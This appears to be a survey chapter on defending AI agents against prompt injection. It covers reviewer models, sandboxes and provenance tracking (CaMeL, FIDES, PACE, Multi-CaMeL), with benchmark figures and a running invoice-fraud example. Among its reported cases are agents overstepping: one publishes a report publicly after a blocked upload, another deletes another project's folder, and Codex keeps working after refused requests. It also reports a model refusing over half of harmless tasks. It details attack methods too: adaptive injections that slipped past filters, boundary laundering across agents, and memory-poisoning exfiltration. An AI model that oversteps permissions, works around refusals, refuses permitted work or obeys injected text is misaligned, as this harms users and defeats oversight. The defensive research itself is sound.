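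Anthropic found that the reviewer was worse at catching overstepping when it was also given the agent's text and the tool results. It missed the fewest cases when it was given neither these nor the user's messages, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The agent reads tool results that the reviewer is not shown, so a separate scanner checks each result before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection.

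Anthropic acknowledges that under this design, if the user never named a particular job number, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found the number in a query or made it up. For the purchasing assistant's invoice, the reviewer would receive "please pay this" and a call to pay the account ending 7745, but not the invoice itself, so it would have no basis for preferring that account to the one ending 2210. The reviewer is told to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a strict reading might block both payments. A provenance label could at least show that the account number came from a PDF.

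#### Checks between agents

Auto mode adds two checks when one agent delegates work to another. Inside a subagent's conversation, the orchestrator's instruction appears where the user's message would be, so anything the orchestrator asks for looks like something the user wanted. Boundary laundering happens in this situation. The reviewer therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's actual words, and it can refuse the handoff.

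When the subagent finishes, the reviewer checks its full history of actions, in case injected text took over the subagent partway. If something looks wrong, the reviewer adds a security warning to the subagent's report but still delivers the report to the orchestrator. Improper actions leave traces in this history, but an invoice reader that opens one PDF and reports the wrong account number may not, because opening the PDF was its job.

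Users would struggle to make these checks themselves. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said there was no real way to see what subagents were doing or what instructions they were following.

#### After a refusal

When the reviewer blocks an action, the session continues. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the framework ends the process. Anthropic later added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, even at the user's request, including sending code or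 secrets outside.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. The November edition of the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, except under the configuration that covers American health data. Agents that developers build with Anthropic's software kit still start in manual mode. According to the handbook, a parent session in auto mode overrides a subagent's own permission mode. If a developer had set the payments agent to ask about every action, an orchestrator in auto mode would therefore override that setting.

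### How much auto mode misses

Anthropic's two articles report different miss rates for dangerous actions, but the figures come from very different tests. The reviewer missed 17% in March and 11% in August (reported as 89% caught).

The 52 cases in March came from real sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards. The agent had gone too far while trying to finish the user's task. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. In one, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the reviewer took this to cover a forced overwrite of the shared history. The commands in the August study were clearly dangerous and had been swapped into the prompt from outside, so there was probably much less doubt about whether the tester had authorised them.

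Anthropic had also changed the reviewer in the meantime. The sample is too small to tell whether it improved. The reviewer missed nine of 52 actions (17%), which is consistent with a true miss rate of anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Other tests give other answers:

| What the reviewer had to stop | Cases | Share it let through |
|---|---|---|
| Real overstepping by agents at Anthropic, March | 52 | 17% |
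| Artificial attempts to leak data, March | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands planted in the tester study, August | 1,053 | 11% |
| Calls beyond what the user had approved, in Li and colleagues' replay | 291 | 98% |

The last row comes from Li and colleagues, who collected 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies and replayed the 1,435 tool calls through auto mode. The developers had been using a different coding assistant. Of the 291 calls that Li and colleagues had marked as going beyond what the user had approved, auto mode stopped six and ConLeash detected 278. In one session, the agent had been working in one project and deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary file operation.

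Li and colleagues marked the calls using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, which gave ConLeash an obvious advantage, and they acknowledge that auto mode was built for a different problem. But the result does not fit well with Anthropic's description of a reviewer that treats the agent's own choices as unauthorised. On this evidence, auto mode is much better at recognising dangerous commands than at noticing that a harmless-looking action, such as paying a second invoice from the same folder, falls outside the user's permission.

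Anthropic also hired the safety company Apollo Research to attack the reviewer for two weeks. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Apollo designed these attacks to make the reviewer fail, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be different.

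### Codex Auto-review

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, a similar reviewer that OpenAI added to its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex relies more heavily on a sandbox, a set of limits on which files and network addresses the agent can reach. Actions within those limits run without review. When the agent needs to exceed them, a second agent, rather than the user, approves or denies the request. With Auto-review on, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives. That is higher than the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's users, but neither rate alone shows how well the requests were judged.

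According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their results. It can also make read-only lookups. OpenAI withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning, which is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's choice. A reviewer that can read the invoice could compare the account number with the supplier's records, if it had access to them, but it would also be reading the attacker's text.

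OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result another way. It interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can overrule a refusal for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry and may refuse again.

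Telling an agent not to look for another route does not prevent it from doing so. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one practitioner described refusing several requests from Codex in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission. After a while, Codex stopped asking and continued working, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. OpenAI says that Auto-review is not a guarantee and covers only actions for which the agent asks to cross a boundary.

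The one direct comparison of the two products comes from Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, using versions from July 2026:

| | Without a reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% (average) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

These are attack success rates. Codex's permission mode cut successful attacks by more than two thirds, though the sandbox may have contributed. Almost nothing can be concluded about auto mode, because the Claude models had already resisted nearly every attack without it. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which lacked safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic build into their browser products. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the tests.

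### Tokens, delay and attention

Anthropic says the reviewer adds a small number of tokens per tool call but doesn't give the number. The overhead stays low because the first stage writes one token and the second runs only on what the first flagged. The second stage can also reuse nearly all the computation from the first, because the two prompts differ only in their last instruction. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for these tokens.

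Neither of Anthropic's articles gives a delay per call, but ConLeash gives a rough idea of how much delay a model can add. Li and colleagues found that a language model took 4.69 seconds per call to work out what the call would do, and that checking the answer against the user's permissions took 8.2 milliseconds. They expect that preparing and storing the model's answers in advance would remove most of the delay.

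A person sitting at the screen is not much slower than an automated reviewer. In the simulated day, people who approved every action spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. When a job runs overnight with nobody at the screen, an action can wait eight hours for approval.

Auto mode also mistakenly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, or about one in 250, and the agent usually recovers by trying again. In the simulated day, people who approved each action let through 94.1% of the necessary actions, compared with 96.9% for those with the model filter. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), but early adopters may differ from other customers in other ways.

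Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A first payment to a new bank account seems to warrant the same review. Such payments are rare enough that the employee may still read the screen, and the automated reviewer has little basis for judging them because it never receives the invoice.

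## Tracking where data came from within one agent

The framework can record where the account number ending 7745 came from, because its own code opened the PDF. In provenance tracking, the framework labels each piece of data as it enters the system, keeps the label attached as the agent works, and checks the label before a write action runs. Computer scientists call the general technique information-flow control and have studied it since the 1970s.

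### Labels and how they combine

A provenance label on a value usually has two parts. The integrity part records whether the value may influence an action, and is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality part records who may see the value. It can be a simple public or secret marking, or a list of permitted readers.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the standard rule for data that an agent derives from other data. The result takes the most restrictive combination of its inputs' labels:

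label(result) = label(*x*₁) ⊔ label(*x*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*xₙ*)

The symbol ⊔ stands for the join operation. If any input is untrusted, the result is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result.

Suppose the agent drafts an email to the supplier using the invoice and an internal budget. The employee and the supplier may read the invoice, while the employee and the finance director may read the budget. Only the employee may read both documents, so the framework would refuse to send the draft to the supplier. The draft is also untrusted, because someone outside the company wrote the invoice.

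Data gets its labels at sources, where it enters the system, such as a file reader or a web search. The framework checks these labels at sinks, the tool calls where data could do harm, such as a payment or an outgoing email.

### The invoice at the sink

Suppose one agent handles the whole job, from reading the invoice to calling the bank, and company policy requires that the account number for any payment come from a trusted source.

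1. The framework labels the employee's message as trusted and the text of the PDF as untrusted.
2. The agent takes the account number, 7745, from the PDF. The number keeps the PDF's label.
3. The agent requests the payment. The framework finds an untrusted value in the account field and holds the call.
4. The framework looks up the supplier in the company's register, which is a trusted source, and finds the account ending 2210. The numbers differ, so it asks the employee to confirm, and the screen can show that 7745 came from the invoice.

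On a genuine invoice, the account number would be 2210. It would still be labelled untrusted, but it would match the register, so the framework could pay without asking. The label shows only that the PDF is the sole evidence for the number, not whether the number is correct. A supplier that really has changed banks will trigger the same check.

If the framework looks up the supplier by the name printed on the invoice, a dishonest company already in the register could bill for goods nobody ordered, and its account would match the register. The name and the $4,200 both come from the untrusted PDF, so the framework should compare them with the purchase order. To do that, it needs a separate label on each argument, because a single label on the call would show only that something in it came from outside.

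Step 2 is harder with a language model than with an ordinary program. When a program copies a number from one variable to another, the framework can follow the copy, but any word a language model writes may depend on any word in its conversation. The safe approach is to give the model's output the combined label of the entire conversation, but this makes every tool call after the agent reads the invoice untrusted, even a payment to an account number that the employee typed. CaMeL and FIDES, the two best-known designs, avoid this by controlling what the planning model reads.

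### CaMeL: write the program first

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. As Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe it, a planning model issues the tool calls but never reads untrusted data directly, while a quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools. In CaMeL, the planning model writes a program. For the invoice, it might look like this:

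```
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
bill = ask_quarantined_model(invoice, ["account", "amount"])
pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

The job then runs as follows:

1. The planning model writes the program from the employee's request alone, before anything opens the invoice.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code in the framework, runs the program. It puts the text of the PDF into the variable "invoice" without showing it to the planning model.
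3. The quarantined model reads the text and returns an account number and an amount.
4. The interpreter records that both values depend on the invoice.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the origin of each argument against the policy for that tool.

The line of grey type might fool the quarantined model into returning 7745. But it cannot add a fourth line to the program, such as one that emails the company's files to the attacker, because the planning model has already written the program. The fixed program protects the choice of actions, but the policy check is needed to protect their details. With the check turned off, CaMeL could still send $4,200 to the wrong account.

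### FIDES: hide values as they arrive

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual working loop, in which the model chooses each step after the last one finishes. It changes what the model sees between steps:

1. A tool returns a result, and the framework labels it.
2. If showing the result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, the framework stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
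3. The model can put that name into a later tool call. The framework substitutes the stored value and keeps its label.
4. If the model needs to know something about the hidden content, it can put a question to a quarantined model without tools, which must answer in a fixed format.
5. Before any consequential action, a policy engine checks the labels.

The fixed format in step 4 limits what an attacker can pass through. Suppose the planning model's question is whether the invoice matches the purchase order, and the format permits only "yes" or "no". The attacker may be able to make the answer wrong, but cannot use it to pass on an account number or an instruction. FIDES includes each value's type in the value's label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer where it would refuse free text.

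Costa and colleagues also define which tasks an agent can complete without looking at hidden values. A task is data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data is. Reading an invoice and paying the stated amount is data independent if the agent can pass the values in variables and just report that it has finished. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is not, because the agent has to read the list to know which tools to call. For such tasks, the planning model needs some information from untrusted text, and someone has to decide how much to allow.

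Hiding values doesn't stop attacks by itself. In the original evaluation on AgentDojo, every planner, including FIDES, allowed practical attacks when the researchers turned off the policy checks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. Using GPT-4o, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner under the same kind of enforcement, because the policies blocked fewer of its actions. The evaluation dates from 2025 and used models that are now well out of date, and the researchers did not tailor the attacks to the defence.

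Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES had become part of the company's Agent Framework. FIDES runs there as middleware, a layer of code between the agent and its tools. It labels data as trusted or untrusted for integrity and, according to Microsoft's documentation, as public, private or user identity for confidentiality.

### Leaks at the edges of tracking

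A tracker can follow every copy of a value and still miss information that leaks through the program's decisions. Garby and colleagues found such a leak in CaMeL. CaMeL blocks an email if the program sends it only when a secret balance is above a threshold. But it misses the leak if the program sets a variable "rich" to true, changes it to false unless the balance is above the threshold, and then sends the email if "rich" is true.

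When the balance is high, the line that sets "rich" to false never runs. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch it takes, so "rich" is still labeled public even though its value now reveals that the balance is high, and the email goes out. Fenton and Denning described this kind of leak in the 1970s.

Garby and colleagues found a second leak outside the interpreter. CaMeL runs the interpreter inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure, and it doesn't track the information that passes through that loop. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on the secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it. An attacker who can cause repeated attempts could recover the whole secret.

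FIDES has deliberate gaps. It doesn't track secrets through decisions that depend on data, and it has an option to let small values, such as a yes or no, pass a policy because they can carry little information. Costa and colleagues left that option off in their tests. Garby and colleagues accept that each choice is defensible, but object that an auditor looking at a particular run can't tell an intended release from a leak.

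These leaks matter more for confidentiality than for integrity, especially when an attacker can influence the program and run it many times. They would not help the attacker who wrote the grey line on the invoice, who needs only to get a wrong account number to the bank.

### When a model rewrites what it read

Security tools for ordinary software use taint tracking, which marks data from untrusted sources and follows the mark through memory. A language model breaks the trail. It can summarise, translate or reword a passage so that no string from the original survives. Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, give three examples:

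- A web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, but to rewrite it in an analyst's style. The memo reveals the diagnosis and treatment without copying a sentence.
- A poisoned search result states that all results must go to an outside address before any code runs. The agent switches to a different tool. The attacker's text has changed the agent's choice, and a search for copied text in the data it sends could find nothing.
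- An agent stores a confidential forecast in its memory on Monday and puts it in a report on Thursday. If the framework kept the labels only while Monday's session ran, the forecast comes back without one.

After the run, NeuroTaint looks for evidence of influence. It uses the logs to build a graph of how data moved through tool calls and memory, and saves the graph between sessions. When it reaches a sink, it first compares the outgoing text with earlier sources, checking for shared words and similar meaning. If it finds no match, it removes or replaces the suspect source and tests whether the agent would still have made the call. In the second example, the call to the outside address depended on the poisoned search result, which suggests that the result caused the call.

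Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows from a source to a sink, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. The benchmark favours NeuroTaint because Cai and colleagues built it around the cases that motivated their design. The two systems also serve different purposes, since FIDES is meant to block dangerous actions before they happen, even if that causes false alarms, whereas NeuroTaint audits finished runs. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list both systems as preprints without peer review and advise more caution about this area than about better-established parts of their survey.

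For the purchasing assistant, NeuroTaint could help an investigator find out which document caused a bad payment. It would not have stopped the payment.

The LLMbda calculus of Garby and colleagues takes the opposite approach, labelling a model's responses without trying to detect what influenced them. It is a small programming language in which every value and every conversation with a model has a label. The conversation's label combines the labels of all the messages the program has sent, and every response takes that label, so paraphrasing cannot remove it. If a message sways the model's choice of tool, that choice carries the label too, because it is part of the response.

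This would quickly make everything untrusted if the program had only one conversation. The language therefore lets a program fork a conversation, use the copy to read the invoice, and then discard the copy, so the invoice text never enters the main conversation. The answer from the copy is still labeled untrusted, and the program needs an explicit "endorse" operation to treat it as trusted. An auditor can search the code for every use of "endorse".

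Garby and colleagues proved a property called noninterference for the language and checked the proof by computer. For integrity, it means roughly that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of the trusted results, though it can affect whether the program finishes. Endorsing a value weakens this guarantee but not the corresponding one for confidentiality. The proof covers programs that a model writes during a run. CaMeL depends on such programs but has no comparable proof.

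They also built an agent in the language and attacked it 1,296 times on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and two attacks succeeded. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. A proof about labels doesn't rule out a bad payment, because a company could still write the wrong policy or endorse a value it shouldn't.

### Attacks that adapt

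Most defences against prompt injection appear effective against fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that rewrites its attacks to suit the defence. Over six rounds, a language model proposes a text to plant, receives only its success rate, generates possible reasons for any failures and revises the text.

In one of their cases, which closely resembles the invoice example, the user asks an agent to pay a bill in a text file. The original attack put a block of instructions in the file, addressed to the AI assistant, and a filter called PIGuard removed nearly all of it. The adapted attack looked like part of the bill, with a payee account under "Remittance Details" and a notice that the payment destination had changed. PIGuard passed the whole file, and the agent paid the attacker. Across all tasks with GPT-4o-mini, adapting the attacks raised their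 success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28.0%.

CaMeL doesn't depend on how the text is worded, and on the banking tasks neither kind of attack succeeded against it with any of the five models. The results across the banking, travel and workplace chat tasks show what that protection cost:

| Model | Utility, no defence | Utility, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
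| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The utility figures are for runs with no attack, and the attack figures are for the adaptive version. With only 57 user tasks and 389 attack cases, small differences mean little, but the drop in utility is large on every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 already resisted most of the attacks, and adding CaMeL prevented about five more of the 389 while causing about 17 more of the 57 tasks to fail. That seems a poor trade for an agent that sorts email, though it may be worthwhile for one that can empty a bank account.

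ROPE, a 2026 system, tracks only the origin of the sensitive arguments in a tool call. It blocks the call if any of them came from untrusted content instead of the user. With GPT-5.4-mini, ROPE completed 66.7% of the tasks and CaMeL completed 52.6%, and 1.8% of attacks succeeded against each. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 59.6% of the tasks, but 4.4% of attacks succeeded. Several researchers worked on both AutoDojo and ROPE, so an independent test would be welcome.

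Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, report much worse security for CaMeL. They ran it on AgentDojo with newer models, and the most successful group of attacks succeeded in 0.32% of cases with Qwen-3.8-27B, 28.14% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 36.09% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

AutoDojo and PACE both test CaMeL with DeepSeek V4 Flash, but report attack success rates of 0.5% and 28.14% respectively. Part of the gap comes from PACE's much harsher test, in which attacks succeeded 99.84% of the time against the same model without any defence, compared with 16.5% in AutoDojo. The versions and policies may also have differed. CaMeL's near-zero rates in AutoDojo therefore don't show that the design performs as well in every setting.

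PACE combines provenance with a check on authority. Just before each tool call, one part looks for a recorded path from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect. Another determines what the call would do, such as which account it would pay, and compares that with what the user's request authorised. On the same AgentDojo test, the most effective group of attacks succeeded in 0.0%, 5.09% and 8.11% of cases with the three models, and utility stayed within three percentage points of the undefended agent's. When Li and colleagues let an attacker adapt to PACE on 30 selected cases, no attack succeeded, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 11%.

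### Over-labelling

The low utility scores all result from over-labelling, also called label creep. Under the join rule, labels only become more restrictive, so an agent that keeps everything it reads will eventually treat almost everything as untrusted or secret. Useful actions then fail along with harmful ones.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measure it as

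*L* = (tool calls that introduce a restrictive label or run under one) / (all tool calls)

If a single agent makes 20 tool calls and reads the invoice on the third, that call and the 17 after it count, so *L* is 18/20, or 90%. If the agent could read the invoice last, *L* would be 5%. The order of the work can therefore matter as much as the amount of untrusted data, although an agent that has to pay an invoice can't put off reading it for long.

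PACE provides a direct test of how much useful work a strict provenance check blocks. Li and colleagues ran its parts separately on a smaller set of cases with Qwen-3.8-27B:

| AgentDojo cases | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Authority check only | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Full system | 0.0% | 67.2% |

The path check stopped every attack, but it did so by blocking most of the agent's work. The full system recovers much of that work by restoring blocked calls that the authority check approves. But restored calls lose the separation from untrusted data that the path check enforced, and Li and colleagues' proof of separation doesn't cover them. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the full system completed only 33.3% of the cases in this smaller set, compared with 66.7% without a defence.

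Splitting the work among several agents helps somewhat. Gregory and colleagues simulated tasks in multi-agent systems without running a language model. Labels spread less far when only a few agents had the sensitive tools, and further when every message went through a central orchestrator. No arrangement removed the problem. They conclude that systems need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label.

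A match in the supplier register or a confirmation can release a blocked value, as in the invoice example. So can a yes-or-no answer from a quarantined model. Each is an intentional gap in the protection, so its safety depends on how narrow it is. A match with one supplier's registered account releases one number, while a rule that trusts all text from the accounts inbox would release the grey line too.

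### Requirements and overhead

The framework first needs a label for every source, and one label per tool is often too coarse. An inbox contains messages from colleagues and from strangers, and a command that prints a folder's contents may mix company files with downloads. If a schema lists the fields a tool returns, each field can have its own label. PACE also needs a schema for each operation and its arguments, and rejects a call that lacks one.

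Developers also have to list the sinks and write a policy for each. Any sink they miss is left unguarded, as the ping command was in Claude Code. The policies can take a lot of work to write and may not carry over to new tasks. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive policies for each set of tasks. They cite an earlier evaluation in which CaMeL completed none of the tasks. In PACE's tests on AgentDyn, CaMeL completed 0% to 3.75% of tasks.

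CaMeL and FIDES also require control over what the model reads. A developer who can only add a check in front of the tools can inspect their arguments but can't keep the invoice text out of the planning model's conversation. The tools must accept stored values in place of text the model generated, and the quarantined model must reliably produce output in a fixed format.

Labels must stay attached to data in storage, and the model must not be able to change them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels and the code that carries them among the parts that must be trustworthy for the rest of the system to be safe. It describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac in which text from an untrusted document entered the app's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker, hidden in the web address of an invisible image. Labeling the stored memory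 as untrusted and adding a check before the app contacted an unknown server could have stopped the attack.

Combining and checking labels takes little computation. Most of the overhead comes from extra model calls, since CaMeL and FIDES may need to call a second model when a task depends on facts in untrusted text. The added machinery can also make the planning model less effective. In the 2025 tests, FIDES had 6.3% lower utility than a basic planner even with its policy checks off, when nothing was blocking its actions. NeuroTaint adds an average of 0.25 seconds for each unit of execution it audits, and about 457 tokens each time it uses a model to check whether a source caused an action. It runs after execution, so the user doesn't wait for it.

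## Provenance across agent boundaries

If the company runs CaMeL separately in the orchestrator, the invoice reader and the payments agent, the provenance labels exist only inside each agent's interpreter. When the orchestrator calls the payments agent, the framework delivers an ordinary sentence without labels, and the payments agent's planning model treats all of it as the user's request, including any text from the PDF.

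Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, demonstrate this boundary laundering in a system where every agent has its own protection.

### Three protected agents and a successful attack

The system had an orchestrator, a database agent, and a notification agent that could send email and Slack messages. All three ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The attacker had planted a request in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

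1. The orchestrator's planning model writes a program that gets the records, has the quarantined model summarise them, and passes the summary to the notification agent.
2. The database agent fetches the records. Its planning model never reads them.
3. The quarantined model summarises the records, and the planted request survives in the summary.
4. The orchestrator's interpreter inserts the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
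5. The notification agent's planning model reads the whole sentence as its user's request. It writes a program that messages Julie and also emails the attacker.

The orchestrator and the database agent ran the same programs as they did without the attack, and the notification agent did what its apparent user asked. Control-flow integrity means that only trusted information determines which tool calls can be made and in what order. Each agent had this property, but the system as a whole did not.

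Peters-Gill and colleagues turned off CaMeL's policy checks because they were testing whether an attacker could add actions. A policy against emailing private data to strangers might not have helped much here, because the notification agent's planning model wrote the applicants' details directly into its program. The details therefore seemed to come from the user, and nothing marked them as database records.

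Protecting each agent separately stops attacks that have to change the plan of the first agent to read the hostile text. In OMNI-Leak, an earlier attack, hostile text in public data causes a database agent to open a private database as well. The attack failed in all five trials when every agent used CaMeL.

### Why the problem is general

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a broader claim about systems in which parent agents call child agents as tools. If such a system has at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity, even when each of its agents has it.

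The proof relies on an "expressivity assumption", which is roughly that agents accept a wide range of requests. For any tool an agent has, some request must make the agent call it and report the result. For any two tools, some request must make the agent call the first and use its result in the input to the second. Calling another agent counts as using a tool.

If the agent with the untrusted tool has a child, some request will make it read the untrusted data and then write the child an instruction based on that data, so the child's plan will depend on the attacker's text. If the agent has only a parent, the parent can ask it for the data and then call it again with an instruction that includes the answer. For example, the invoice reader has no child, but the orchestrator could ask it to read the invoice and then tell it to carry out whatever next step the invoice describes.

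The claim shows only that a dangerous request exists, and the employee may never type one. It also depends on the child agent accepting free text. If the payments agent accepted only an amount and an account number in fixed fields, and always ran the same steps, the invoice could supply a wrong amount or account number but could not change the steps. This is an easy fix for narrow jobs, but it gives up the flexibility that leads people to use an agent.

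### One channel for instructions and one for data

Multi-CaMeL, the remedy that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, splits each call to a child agent into two parts. The purchasing orchestrator's program might contain this call:

```
payments_agent(
    message = "Pay the supplier the given amount.",
    variables = {"account": bill.account, "amount": bill.amount}
)
```

The payments agent's planning model reads the message. It can write a program that uses the variables by name, but it never sees their contents. The interpreter enforces two rules:

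- The message must not depend on the output of any tool. If the orchestrator's program tries to insert the account number or a summary of the invoice into the sentence, the interpreter refuses the call.
- Values in the second channel keep their provenance labels when they reach the child.

The first rule restores control-flow integrity. Every agent's plan now depends only on trusted text, so the plans together form one large plan, and text in the invoice cannot add steps to it.

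The second rule matters more for the $4,200 payment. Without a policy on payments, multi-CaMeL would still pay the account ending 7745, as CaMeL would. The label lets the payments agent's interpreter apply such a policy to a value that another agent read. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies off in all their tests, so their results don't measure how well this second protection works.

Untrusted data can still influence which of the planning model's prewritten branches a program takes, which is called branch steering. Suppose the orchestrator's program pays urgent invoices at once and queues the rest for Friday. An attacker who writes "urgent" on an invoice gets paid today but cannot add a third option. The noninterference property that Garby and colleagues proved for their language would rule out this influence. Like CaMeL, Multi-CaMeL also fails to account for branches that a program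 does not take, so the current interpreter sometimes misses that a message depends on untrusted data.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a related design that gives the quarantined part more freedom. A subagent can read untrusted data and still call tools, but the framework then restricts its calls based on the labels it has picked up. The subagent returns a labelled value that the outer agent can pass on without reading. An invoice reader built this way could look up the purchase order itself after opening the PDF.

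### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

To test multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, which divides AgentDojo's tools among two to four subagents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attack cases for each model in each configuration, and separately ran the 97 ordinary tasks with no attack:

| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL | Separate CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | Utility: no CaMeL | Separate CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
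|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Average attack success fell from 12.9% with no CaMeL to 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from protecting the agents individually. The remaining 0.2% is about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, all through boundary laundering.

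An attacker who knew about the boundary could probably succeed more often than that against separate CaMeL agents. AgentDojo's planted instructions were written for single agents, and the job-applicant attack shows what can happen when such instructions reach the right agent. That demonstration and the proof are therefore stronger evidence for multi-CaMeL than the elimination of the last 0.2%. Zero successes in 949 cases is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4% for each model.

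No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, so the benchmark cannot show any security benefit for that model. Protection did reduce its utility by more than 20 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, and point to a large public competition in which adaptive attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested.

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the test environment with prompt injection. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

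They also measured lost utility on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialist agents handle industrial maintenance tasks with no attacker. They removed 29 tasks that nobody could complete as written, such as queries for missing data, which left 112. Separate CaMeL agents lowered utility by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the losses averaged 13.4 points and another 0.85.

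Individual models varied widely around the 3.2-point average. GPT-4.1 lost a further 16.1 points when moving from separate CaMeL to multi-CaMeL, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gained 6.3. Some of that variation is noise, since 112 tasks is a small sample, but GPT-4.1's drop is probably too large to be noise alone. On MultiAgentDojo, the same change lowered scores by 8.7 points on average and by 7.2 for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the extra loss modest, which is fair for the strongest models on AssetOpsBench but rather generous elsewhere.

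Most of the failures occurred because a CaMeL agent cannot add a step to its fixed program when a result shows that it needs one. Sometimes a subagent also failed to find the exact data requested and returned something close, such as readings for a different period, and the parent's program carried on with the wrong data. In the purchasing assistant, the invoice reader might return April's invoice when it cannot find March's, and the orchestrator would pass April's amount to the payments agent.

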